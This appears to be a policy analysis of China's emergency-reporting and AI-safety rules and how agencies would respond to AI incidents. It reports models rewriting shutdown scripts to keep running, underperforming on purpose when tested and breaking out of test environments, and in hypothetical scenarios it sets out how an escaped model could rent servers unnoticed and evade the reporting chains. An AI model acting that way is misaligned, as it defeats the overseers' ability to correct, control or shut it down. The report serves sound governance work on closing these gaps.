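Suppose engineers at a provincial grid company notice at 02:00 that an AI agent is moving through the network that controls its substations. The agent got in with stolen passwords and has begun to lock operators out. The company's control systems count as critical information infrastructure, and the company immediately grades the incident as major.

The protection department here is the National Energy Administration. Under the power industry's cybersecurity rules, it decides which of the sector's systems are critical infrastructure and oversees the response to incidents. If everyone took the full time allowed, the reports would go as follows.

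| Latest time | Elapsed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 0 minutes | The engineers recognise the incident. The company grades it, starts its emergency plan and tries to isolate the affected systems. |
| 03:00 | 60 minutes | The company tells the National Energy Administration and the police. |
| 03:30 | 90 minutes | **The National Energy Administration tells the CAC and the MPS in parallel.** |
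| After 03:30 | No fixed deadline | The CAC's emergency office assesses the case, contacts other departments and may propose a Level I response. |
| As facts emerge | No fixed hour | The company reports the cause, the agent's route and any important changes. |
| 30 days after the response ends | | The company sends a final report on causes, harm and lessons. |

Ninety minutes could be slow for this kind of intruder, because an agent working at machine speed could reach many substations in an hour. It is fast for a bureaucracy, though, and a competent company would probably call sooner.

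The CAC and the MPS both receive notice at 03:30, but local police have known since 03:00 and can pass the news up their own hierarchy without waiting for the energy regulator. The MPS could therefore have investigators on the way to the control centre before the CAC has heard anything. This would not put the police in command, but they might be the only agency with people on site when the first decisions have to be made.

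The measures set no deadlines after 03:30, so the CAC has no fixed time in which to brief Cai Qi, propose a headquarters or ask for a regional network cut-off. They also do not require anyone to call the company that built the AI model, though that call could matter more than some of the official ones. Once informed, the developer might be able to suspend the account the agent is using or tell the engineers how the model tends to behave.

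The half-hour deadline for telling the CAC and the MPS applies only to major and especially major incidents. Under a 2023 draft of the grading guidelines, an incident was especially major if, for example, it stopped critical infrastructure entirely for six hours, cut power or other basic services to more than 10 million people, or caused direct losses above 100 million yuan. The final figures may differ, though the threshold for leaked personal information stayed at 100 million people.

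An agent that has entered a control network but not yet switched anything off meets none of those numerical tests. The draft also covered other especially serious threats to national security or public order, and the grid company could report early under that clause. But it would have to judge how dangerous the agent was from a few odd log entries. If it waited for a blackout before reporting, the parallel notice could come hours after the best time to act.

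### What the police can do on their own authority

The amended Cybersecurity Law makes the CAC responsible for "overall coordination" and leaves the police, the telecoms regulator and others to supervise within their own fields, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The State Council's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure similarly have the MPS guide and supervise the protection of that infrastructure under the CAC's coordination. Given the rule of rank, coordination probably means that the CAC can convene a meeting with the MPS and expect a response.

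The police supervise systems day to day through graded protection (等级保护). Operators sort their systems into five grades by how much harm a failure would cause, and register those in the second grade and above with the police. Wu Danjun (吴丹君) of the law firm Guantao explains in a 2018 note that damage to a system in the third grade or above would seriously harm public order or harm national security. In an emergency, the police could use these records to find out what an important system does and whom to call. Police inspectors can also enter a company's offices and machine rooms to check its security, even when they do not suspect a crime.

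In July 2020 the MPS tried to combine this supervision with the protection of critical infrastructure. *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020), translated by the Stanford-based project DigiChina, is addressed to every central ministry and every company owned by the central government. "Guiding opinions" was probably the strongest form the rule of rank allowed. A passage DigiChina published also lists cloud computing, big data and other new technologies among the things to protect. Many AI systems run on these technologies, so the police have a plausible claim to supervise them without a new AI law.

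The police have much stronger powers once they open a criminal case. Breaking into a computer system or sabotaging one can be a crime, and police can then search premises, question people and make arrests under criminal procedure law, even if the CAC has not declared a response level. They can also demand technical help from a company. Wu notes that under the Cybersecurity Law as it stood in 2018, a company that refused such help to the police or state security faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Few large AI companies would want to refuse the police, even though a fine of that size is small for them.

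Of all police work, collecting evidence could most easily interfere with recovery. In 2016 the supreme court, the top prosecutor's office and the MPS jointly issued a rule requiring investigators to seize and seal the original storage device whenever they can. But to restore power quickly, a grid company might need to wipe an infected machine, reinstall the software and return it to service within minutes.

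Preserving evidence while restoring systems is harder when an AI agent is involved, because some of the best evidence may exist only in a computer's working memory and be lost when the computer is turned off. The 2016 rule allows investigators to copy data when seizure is impractical, and the 2017 plan calls for responders to preserve evidence while they contain the damage. A sensible team would copy what it could and then let the engineers rebuild, but copying takes time. If the power were out, someone would have to decide how long to delay restoring it to collect evidence, and the public rules do not appear to specify who.

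The two agencies could also disagree about when to cut the intruder off. Police sometimes learn more by watching a hacker than by locking them out at once, because the connection may lead to a suspect. The CAC and the energy regulator would normally want the connection closed. If the intruder is an AI agent that can copy itself, closing it would usually be the right choice, since each extra minute could let the agent spread to another network.

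The CAC and the police may well also disagree about what to tell the public. According to Wu, only government departments at provincial level or above may issue official cybersecurity warnings, so the grid company could not issue one itself. The CAC might want a quick official statement to stop rumours about a foreign attack, while detectives might prefer silence to avoid alerting whoever launched the agent. Or the police might want to appeal for witnesses while the CAC preferred that nobody discuss the incident online.

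These conflicts are inferences from each agency's purpose, and there is no well-documented public case of the two clashing over how to restore a service. In many incidents they may cooperate without much trouble. The risk of conflict is greatest in the first hours, before a senior leader takes over, because the police would be using powers they already hold while the CAC would be asking them to wait.

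### AI emergencies that start outside a harmed network

The reporting measures define a cybersecurity incident as an event that damages a network or information system, or the data or business applications in it, and also harms the country, society or the economy. Possible causes include human error, attacks, software defects and events beyond anyone's control. An AI agent's accidental deletion of a bank's records would qualify, even with no hacker involved.

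If a small group used a chatbot to help make a dangerous pathogen, this would not trigger the cybersecurity incident rules, because the chatbot and its servers would have worked normally. The first sign would be sick people, whom hospitals would report through the health system. The Cyberspace Administration might learn that AI was involved only when investigators looked at a suspect's computer.

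The measures would also not cover a warning from a laboratory, because the definition of a cybersecurity incident, unlike the legal definition of an emergency, requires the harm to have occurred. If a developer tested a new model and found that it could plan an attack on a power grid, or that it hid its abilities from its testers, the developer would have nothing to report under these rules, even though this is probably when a disaster would be easiest to prevent. AI-specific guidance for developers uses other categories, which may cover some of these cases.

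A careful escaped model might not trigger the chain either. It could rent servers with real money through an ordinary-looking account, so the cloud company would see a paying customer and no damage. The escape itself could count as a data leak if the authorities classed the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, as "important data", a legal category with special protection. It is unclear whether they would, and a developer that was unsure would have a reason to decide that the weights did not qualify.

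Another problem is that the measures apply to operators of networks in China, but the harm could occur abroad. If an agent running on servers in Guizhou shut down hospital networks in another country, the Chinese servers might still be working normally. The Chinese government could learn of the attack from a foreign government before any Chinese company reported it.

The cybersecurity plans also mostly exclude AI-written propaganda. Cangxi's plan, for example, leaves harmful content to a separate plan. Incidents involving state secrets follow their own reporting rules, so an AI emergency in a military or classified laboratory could reach the leadership without passing through the CAC's hotline or its provincial offices.

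The chain can also stop being the main one partway through a response. Wu notes that if a cybersecurity incident leads to a wider emergency or a workplace accident, the general laws on emergencies and work safety apply under the Cybersecurity Law. A blackout that stopped trains and hospital equipment would be such an emergency. The CAC would presumably keep working on the network, but local governments and the emergency ministry would also have claims to direct the response on the ground.

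Some emergencies that begin outside the chain would enter it later, when a network was damaged. For example, an escaped model that had been quiet for two weeks might break into a hospital's systems to get more computing power. The hospital would make the first report, knowing only that someone had got into its network. Officials would treat it as an ordinary intrusion until they worked out for themselves that the intruder was a missing AI model.

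## The industry ministry's own emergency plans and vulnerability reporting

The industry ministry, MIIT, has its own reporting chain alongside the CAC's. It runs emergency plans for data, the public internet and factory control systems, and software companies must tell it about security flaws in their products. MIIT also licenses the telecoms operators and the companies that sell cloud and data-centre services. If Beijing decided to cut off an AI system's connections or computing power, MIIT would probably contact the company.

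### The 2024 plan for data incidents

MIIT issued a trial emergency plan for data security incidents (工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案) on 29 October 2024 (Mok 2024, *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Contingency Plan for Data Security Incidents*). The plan took effect on 1 November and covers events in which someone alters, damages, leaks, or illegally obtains or uses data, and so harms national security, the public interest, or the rights of a person or organisation.

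Most Chinese AI developers probably fall under it. Han Kun read a 2021 draft of MIIT's data rules as covering all software and IT service companies and every company with a telecoms licence.

A company grades its own incident and must immediately report anything in the top three grades to the local industry regulator. That could be the provincial industry department or the provincial communications administration, which handles telecoms. If the regulator thinks the incident is major or especially major, it must phone the ministry within 10 minutes and send a written report within 30.

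The table gives two of the 2024 plan's tests for each grade. Other tests cover matters such as factory shutdowns and network failures. An incident needs to meet only one test to qualify for a grade.

| Response level | Direct loss (yuan) | People whose personal data is affected | Who starts the response | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (especially major) | 1 billion or more | 100 million or more | The national data security coordination mechanism, or MIIT with its leading group's approval | MIIT's data security mechanism |
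| II (major) | 100 million to 1 billion | 10 million to 100 million | MIIT's data security mechanism | The same body |
| III (relatively significant) | 50 million to 100 million | 1 million to 10 million | The local industry regulator | The same regulator |
| IV (general) | Under 50 million | Under 1 million | The company | The company |

MIIT's "data security mechanism" is an internal working group, and the ministry's Cybersecurity Management Bureau (网络安全管理局) leads its daily work. For a Level I or II response, it must report to the ministry's leading group for cybersecurity by phone within 20 minutes and in writing within 40. These limits run from "discovery", but the plan doesn't specify whose. Even under the interpretation that allows more time, the leading group should get a call within half an hour after the local regulator learns of a major incident.

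The plan is slightly inconsistent about who commands a response. One clause names the leading group for especially major incidents, while another names the mechanism for a Level I response. The bureau would most likely run the response and refer major decisions to the leading group. The minister would normally head such a group, so the vacant minister's post at MIIT could slow those decisions.

The national data security coordination mechanism (国家数据安全工作协调机制) is above MIIT. MIIT must report major and especially major incidents to its office "in accordance with relevant regulations", but the plan sets no deadline in minutes. When MIIT issues a red warning, the highest level, it must also send it to the office.

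Under the Data Security Law, the Party's central national security body sets up the national mechanism. MIIT's reports therefore go towards the Central National Security Commission, while the CAC's go to the cyberspace commission. Cai Qi has a role in both commissions, so both sets of reports might reach him. They could also be brought together earlier if CAC officials help staff the mechanism's office, but MIIT's plan does not specify who works there and does not mention the CAC.

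### What the data plan would catch

Unlike the CAC's reporting measures, MIIT's plan requires some reports before any harm occurs. A company that thinks a relatively significant data incident may happen must tell the local regulator immediately. If a developer found in testing that its model had tried and failed to copy its own weights to an outside server, the developer would plausibly have a duty to report the attempt, even though no data had leaked. The duty is much less clear if the tests show only that the model could plan an attack on a power grid, because no data is at risk.

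The theft of a model's weights would fit the plan's definition of an incident, since the thief has illegally obtained the company's data. The incident's grade is harder to determine. A leading model might cost more than a billion yuan to develop, but the developer still has its copy and could argue that its direct loss is small. A regulator could also class the incident as serious because it threatens national security, but would have to judge what the model can do.

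Like the CAC's procedures, MIIT's reporting form allows a company to leave some details open at first and includes no question about whether an AI system was involved.

### Orders to telecoms and cloud companies

MIIT's emergency plan for the public internet dates from November 2017. It sets up an emergency office led by the CAC and MIIT, according to CMS. Internet companies and network operators report incidents to this office and to MIIT's local branch. The office and the branches then set the response level and can tell companies to filter traffic, close ports or temporarily shut down systems.

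The grades in this plan depend mainly on damage to the internet itself. An incident gets the top grade if, for example, users across the country lose access or a virus spreads nationwide on a large scale. An escaped model would gain little from causing either, because it needs a working internet too. To give the escape a high grade, officials might have to treat the model's copies as a kind of virus.

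MIIT can also address the operators directly. It sent its August 2017 measures on threats to the public internet to China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom by name, and to internet companies and the bodies that manage domain names. The measures cover the addresses and control servers that attackers use and the malicious programs they spread. They cite the Telecommunications Regulations and the Cybersecurity Law as their legal basis.

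The amended Cybersecurity Law supports a targeted order fairly well. Once an incident occurs, Article 57 directs the authorities to require network operators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" (CSET's translation) to stop the harm from spreading. An order to a cloud company to suspend one customer's servers seems to fit. However, the article does not name MIIT or list shutting down computers among the measures.

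Article 60 covers regional cut-offs, which need the State Council's approval, and its boundary with Article 57 could be important in an AI emergency. Suspending one account would fall under Article 57 and cutting off a province under Article 60, but cutting off a cluster of data centres that serves banks and hospitals in several cities is somewhere in between. A cautious MIIT official would probably ask the State Council first, which might delay the response by an hour or more.

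No public rule appears to give MIIT an explicit power to cut off an AI model's computing power. In most cases it may not need one, because the three big telecoms operators are state-owned and a private cloud company depends on its licence. The law also allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for neglecting basic security duties if, for instance, critical infrastructure loses its main functions as a result. A company would have only minutes to weigh all this before refusing an urgent order, and most would probably comply and dispute the order later.

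The larger problem is knowing what to switch off. Suppose an escaped model is renting servers from three cloud companies under false names. MIIT can reach all three companies quickly, but it needs someone else, perhaps the developer or CNCERT, to identify the accounts. Cutting the servers' network connections would stop the model from reaching other systems but leave it running. Shutting down the servers would stop the copies running on them but might destroy evidence the police wanted. MIIT could not order a data centre abroad to do either.

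MIIT has a more direct role in factories. Under its 2017 guide to incidents in industrial control systems, companies must respond to an attack immediately and keep the ministry informed. MIIT can send a team to the site to direct and coordinate the response, and can bring in technical specialists. If an AI agent took over a chemical plant's controls and caused a fire, this team could arrive while the emergency ministry was fighting it. The guide predates the emergency ministry, and its response provisions do not cover how the team would work with the fire service.

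### Three vulnerability databases

Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can exploit) in those products to MIIT within two days. The two-day limit still applies, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*. MIIT, the CAC and the police ministry issued the rules jointly, according to Mok (2021) in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. The CAC coordinates supervision, while MIIT has general charge of it and directly supervises the telecoms and internet industries, according to Han Kun.

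Three official databases collect these flaws. The table draws on *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

| Database | Who runs it | Where its reports come from | Who else sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVDB | MIIT's Cybersecurity Management Bureau | Companies, which must report | The police ministry and CNCERT |
| CNVD | CNCERT, under the CAC | Volunteers, partner databases and the NVDB | Security companies and other partners, including an office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) |
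| CNNVD | The MSS | Security companies that join as partners | The public, but apparently only flaws already public elsewhere |

MIIT should therefore be the first government body to learn of a flaw that a company finds in its own product. The bureau that runs the NVDB also leads the work on data incidents, so it could connect a newly reported flaw with an attack already under way. CNCERT and the police get the report later, and the rules, as Cary and Del Rosso describe them, set no deadline for passing it on.

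The MSS can learn about software flaws in two ways. A report to MIIT can reach it through CNCERT, because the Beijing office of the MSS bureau that oversees the CNNVD is one of CNCERT's partners. The MSS also receives reports directly from security companies, 151 of which were its partners in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership rules that these companies must supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Top-tier partners must also warn the MSS about at least ten critical flaws a year that they see attackers using. If an AI system began exploiting an unknown flaw, a security company might spot the attack and tell the MSS before the software's maker knew about the flaw.

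The MSS may have reasons not to pass the warning on, because it is a spy service as well as a defender. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concludes that the MSS conducts espionage using flaws submitted to the government. If an escaped model were exploiting a flaw that the MSS was also using, the MSS would have to decide whether to give up its access so that others could fix the flaw. It would probably do so once the damage in China was serious, but no public rule seems to require this.

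CNCERT's database, the CNVD, issues more of the visible warnings. Its bulletin for 6–12 January 2025 recorded 260 flaws, 131 of them high-risk. That week CNCERT's branches handled 557 cases affecting important local bodies, and the CNVD sent one warning to major industries such as banking and energy and none to the main telecoms operators.

Mandatory reporting to MIIT may have weakened this older system. The CNVD published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that MIIT was not passing reports to the manufacturers, since the CNVD would otherwise have published the flaws once patches came out. At least one foreign manufacturer told them that it reported flaws in its own products to MIIT and received no reports in return. The evidence is limited, but a reporting system that collects warnings without passing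 them on would be dangerous in a fast-moving emergency.

The NVDB had five specialist branches in 2023, including ones for connected cars and mobile apps, but none for AI. The ministry has since used its vulnerability work to warn about an AI agent, OpenClaw. An ordinary security flaw in AI software fits the rules well, but a model's tendency to deceive its operators probably does not, because it is a behaviour and there may be no faulty code to patch.

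### Log4Shell

The best-known test of the two-day rule came less than three months after it took effect. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that programs use to record what they do. The flaw, later called Log4Shell, let an attacker take complete control of a computer, and Log4j was running on a huge number of devices.

On 24 November Chen emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. Apache released a patch on 6 December, though attackers had probably started using the flaw before then, according to SecurityWeek. The flaw became widely known on 9 December. A third party told MIIT about it that day, fifteen days after Chen's email, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

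MIIT publicly called the flaw high-risk and confirmed that Alibaba Cloud had not reported it to the ministry, Yu writes in *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud*. On 22 December the *21st Century Business Herald*, a Chinese newspaper, reported that MIIT had suspended the company for six months as a partner in its threat-intelligence platform. The ministry would then decide whether to resume the partnership based on what Alibaba had done to correct the problem. The *South China Morning Post*'s *Apache Log4j bug* notes that MIIT published no statement about the suspension. Alibaba, which owns the *Post*, did not comment.

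It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the rule. According to the law firm Garrigues, suppliers that find a flaw in someone else's component must tell its maker immediately, as Chen did. The two-day duty to tell MIIT would also have applied if the flaw affected Alibaba's own products, as it very likely did. But the *South China Morning Post* describes the law as only encouraging companies to tell the government first, and MIIT never publicly explained its reasoning.

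The case is good evidence that MIIT can learn of a serious danger late even when a large Chinese company finds it first. Chen followed the security industry's normal practice of telling the people who can fix the flaw. An engineer who saw a foreign AI model misbehaving might likewise contact its developer, which could well be the fastest way to stop it. Since 2021, Chinese companies have had a clear reason to call MIIT as well.

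The case is much weaker evidence about whether MIIT would command an emergency response. MIIT punished a partner afterwards, but nobody reported that it ordered Alibaba to disconnect a server or close a service during the attacks. The known penalty, the loss of the partnership, was also mild. It might have hurt Alibaba Cloud's business and prestige somewhat, but the company kept running China's largest cloud.

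### Overlap with the CAC

A large data leak at an AI company would probably trigger both reporting chains. The company would have to tell its local industry regulator immediately and its provincial cyberspace office within four hours. The consultancy Protiviti also listed industry regulators among the recipients of incident reports in its chart of the CAC's 2023 draft. No published rule appears to let one report satisfy both chains.

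The two agencies also grade incidents differently. An attack that costs an ordinary company 20 million yuan is above the CAC's reporting threshold of 5 million but below MIIT's of 50 million. A loss of 200 million would be "major" for MIIT but "especially major" under the CAC's 2023 draft. If the CAC kept that grading, its officials could be proposing a national headquarters while MIIT was running a Level II response by itself.

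The law firm Han Kun observed in 2022 that the two agencies' draft data rules partly overlapped, though with different emphases. The Data Security Law makes industry regulators responsible for data in their own sectors and has the CAC coordinate the security of online data. This division is reasonable for writing rules, but a leak from a cloud company falls under both agencies' responsibilities.

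On paper, the CAC has the stronger claim to coordinate the response. The 2025 national emergency plan assigns it incidents of network data security, and that plan carries far more authority than MIIT's trial plan, which also requires industry regulators to cooperate with other departments. But coordination does not let the CAC command MIIT, and no published rule appears to settle what happens if the two disagree about switching off a data centre. The CAC could try calling the cloud company itself, but the company would then have conflicting instructions from the CAC to shut down and from MIIT, which controls its licence, to wait.

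## Emergency guidance for AI developers in the 2025 response guide and the 2026 safety framework

The emergency rules of the CAC and MIIT cover AI only when it damages a network or puts data at risk. Two other documents deal with AI directly: a 2025 guide to handling emergencies in generative AI services, and the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached its third version in September 2026. Both come from TC260, the standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, and neither is binding. They assign most of the work to companies, so it is unclear which government agency would take over if a company could not cope.

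### The 2025 emergency guide

TC260 opened a two-week consultation on a draft of the guide (生成式人工智能服务安全应急响应指南) on 18 December 2024 and adopted the final version on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on TC260 guide to generated artificial intelligence service security*. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) lists it as "practical guidelines" from the committee's secretariat. These are less formal than a national standard, and companies are not legally required to follow them.

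The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, which Zhang and colleagues trace to a 2023 national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. The standard's categories are malicious programs, network attacks, data incidents, harmful content, equipment failures, operations that break the rules, hidden weaknesses, abnormal behaviour, events beyond anyone's control, and "other". Under these headings, the guide covers AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering, and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

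In the 2023 standard, "abnormal behaviour" means unusual patterns of access or traffic on a network. A model that escaped human control might produce such patterns, but its developer could just as easily classify the escape as a network attack or a data incident. A disease outbreak that began with a chatbot's advice is harder to classify. The closest category is probably harmful content, because the chatbot gave an answer it should have refused.

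The guide does not seem to have been written mainly for such cases. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, finds that it refers only briefly to frontier risks. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) goes further by describing the guide in its headline as a standard for content control, which is perhaps a little unfair because the guide also deals with cyberattacks.

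Incidents are graded at four levels of severity. A company sets the level based partly on the importance of the affected AI service and its data, and partly on business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The 2023 standard also counts harm to society. An experimental model has no customers or revenue, so its escape could look minor on the first two criteria. Harm to society could raise the level, but someone would have to predict that harm in the first hour, before it happened.

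The response itself has four phases, which TC260 took from the Emergency Response Law. An official at any emergency bureau would recognise them.

- **Prevention and preparedness:** the provider invests in its emergency arrangements before anything goes wrong.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** it watches its service continuously, preferably with automated, real-time checks on what users type and what the model answers.
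- **Response and rescue:** it acts quickly to deal with the emergency.
- **Recovery and reconstruction:** it reviews how well its own response worked.

Checks on what users type could catch someone asking a company's chatbot for help with a pathogen, but would miss the same person running a downloaded model at home. They would also miss a model that the company's own researchers were testing, unless the company applied the checks inside its laboratory too.

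The guide is voluntary, so any duty to inform the provincial cyberspace office, the local industry regulator or the police comes from the separate reporting rules. A company whose emergency meets none of those rules' conditions may be free not to disclose it.

### Loss of control in Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity awareness week. The framework is much broader than the emergency guide. It classifies AI risks and recommends technical and governance measures against them.

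Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A developer that had ignored it would probably have more to explain after an accident.

The authors clearly take loss of control seriously. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), they write that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction could go beyond human prediction and control. A box on unexpected behaviour, which they base on industry reports, describes three kinds of case:

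- Models that received an order to shut down rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept working.
- Models that noticed they were in a test did worse on purpose or hid what they had done.
- Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of the test environment and into real outside systems.

The first and third are small-scale versions of the escape that could happen in a frontier AI emergency. The framework also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and for timely measures against risks to human survival.

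Its instructions on emergency response are much less detailed. The fifth principle calls for building a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for keeping AI under human control at all times. Xi Jinping listed the last three parts of that system to the Politburo in April 2025. Seventeen months later, TC260 still described them as something to build, and the principle does not assign the work to any agency.

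Zhang and colleagues note that Version 2.0, from September 2025, already made preventing loss of control a principle and called for more agreement on tackling it together. On this point, the third version mainly keeps the principle and supports it with reported cases.

The framework's passage on cyberattacks gives a slight hint that the CAC would lead the response to an attack by an AI agent. TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate task could break the rules and attack a computer system on its own initiative. In a serious case, this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning. The 2025 national plan makes the CAC responsible for cybersecurity incidents, which would include an AI attack if officials described it in the framework's terms.

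### Who does what under the framework

Under the framework, government departments concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and evaluation, according to state broadcaster CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies build safety into every step from design to withdrawal and keep their own emergency procedures for finding a problem, locating its source and dealing with it. On this description, the government works mostly before an emergency and companies mostly during one. That division is sensible for a faulty chatbot but would not be enough for an AI system that was switching off hospitals, because no company could direct the hospitals, the grid and the police.

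The framework's principle on coordination calls for clear responsibilities among model developers, service providers and users, and for a combination of government supervision, industry self-discipline and public scrutiny. It does not divide responsibilities among ministries.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that governance across fields needs strengthening. Wang's example, CNR reports, was the overlap between data security and personal information protection. The CAC already has a leading role in both, so this is an easier problem than getting MIIT and the police to agree on when to shut down a data centre.

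The framework also has a scale for grading risk, which version 2.0 introduced, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Under version 3.0, the grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The framework grades a system before any incident, while the levels in the emergency guide grade the damage afterwards. A very capable agent in a power company could have a high risk grade for years without causing an incident. Officials could still use the grade in an emergency to decide which systems to worry about first.

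Version 3.0 treats AI agents separately and gives them a nine-page appendix, three times the length of the one on grading. Wen said the change was made because agents' online actions can now affect the physical world. TC260 lists risks including stolen credentials, hijacked goals, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. If any of these affected an agent at a chemical plant, the emergency ministry could have to respond as well as the CAC.

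The CAC's influence is clearer in who wrote the framework. CNCERT organised the drafting of version 2.0 under the CAC's guidance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Research labs, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei also took part, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it a cross-organisational effort.

TC260 itself organised the work on version 3.0, again under the CAC's guidance. The release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre as two of the bodies involved. It does not mention CNCERT, though CNCERT may be among the unnamed specialist institutions that helped. If CNCERT did have a smaller role this time, that would be a pity, since its staff would have to track an escaped model. The change reveals little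 about the balance between ministries, because CNCERT and both named bodies belong to the CAC's own system. The notice names no other ministry.

### What registration and pre-release tests can detect

Dangerous models are best found before release, and China checks models at that stage. Under the CAC's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider must register its model and pass a security assessment if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise the public.

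Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a model far more capable than anything on sale, test it for months and have it write the company's own code without registering it. If the model escaped during that time, the CAC would never have examined it.

The tests also mostly cover other dangers. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654, lists 31 risks in five groups: unsafe content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of individual rights, and unreliable service. Providers must also keep records showing that their training data complied with the rules and that they have a sound plan for monitoring the model in use. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* concludes that such standards reflect the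 leadership's worry about output the Party finds objectionable. A model could pass by handling political questions correctly and still be able to plan an attack on a power grid.

TC260 has considered going further. In a text released in February 2024, it told providers to "pay close attention" to long-term risks. The text mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons, according to Zhang and colleagues. By May, the draft of the national standard focused mainly on content such as pornography, hate speech and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). The final standard does not require tests for the catastrophic risks mentioned in the February text.

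Enforcement may be weak even for the tests that exist. In its introduction to the final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly. Wang, the CAC official, acknowledged that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails.

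Missing a danger before release is especially serious with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of China's leading developers publish such models. TC260 notes that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy at once. If a developer discovered a week after release that its model could help make a pathogen, the CAC could order the company's app offline but could not recall the downloaded copies, many of which might be abroad.

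Some Chinese organisations do test for dangerous abilities. Zhang and colleagues cite a November 2025 report by CAICT, the research academy under MIIT, which evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often non-experts could get complete attack code. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but has not published the results. Of 13 Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey, only three had published any risk evaluation results. The others may have run tests and kept the results private, and the government could know as little about them as the public does.

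### Dangers that a developer finds in its own laboratory

As of December 2026, no public rule appears to require a Chinese developer to report that a model in its laboratory has a dangerous capability. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, but AI Safety in China finds that the amendment created no new legal requirements.

An escape is more complicated because parts of several rules might apply. The table lists four discoveries in rough order of seriousness. The interpretations in the last column are inferred from the rules' definitions.

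| What the developer finds | Closest reporting rule | Who would hear first | Would the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test shows that the model can plan an attack on a power grid | None | Nobody, unless the company volunteers the result | No |
| The model tries to copy its weights to an outside server and fails | MIIT's data incident plan | Local industry regulator | Plausibly, as a data incident that may happen |
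| The model gets out and quietly rents servers | MIIT's data incident plan; the general duty to report emergencies | Local industry regulator or local government | Plausibly, but the company could dispute it |
| The escaped copies break into a hospital's network | The CAC's incident reporting measures | Provincial cyberspace office, from the hospital | Yes, once the damage passes the threshold |

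The general duty to report emergencies applies to sudden events, so it could cover the third case but is a poor fit for the first. A test result showing that a model has gradually become good at hacking can be alarming, but it is hardly a sudden event. The government would also have the most time to prepare in the first case.

Fear of being sued might make developers more careful. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that an opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes the provider of AI software liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A company that found a serious danger in its own tests and released the model anyway would presumably be in a bad position in court. This gives companies a reason to fix the model, but not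 necessarily to call the CAC. It might even lead some to test less, to avoid creating an embarrassing record.

Since January 2026, California has gone further by requiring large developers to tell the state within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A similar rule in China would alert the authorities early if a model escaped, but it wouldn't require developers to report a worrying test result if nobody was in immediate danger.

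### The proposal for frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues propose closing much of this gap with frontier safety policies. In these policies, a developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do when a model has them. For instance, a company could commit to testing whether each new model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. If one could, the company would secure the model's weights and not release it to the public until its safeguards worked. Staff would not have to decide whether and how to respond after the result came in.

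Several Western developers already have policies of this kind. The closest Chinese equivalent is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets yellow lines for early warning and red lines for unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line gets more protection and oversight. A model that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release.

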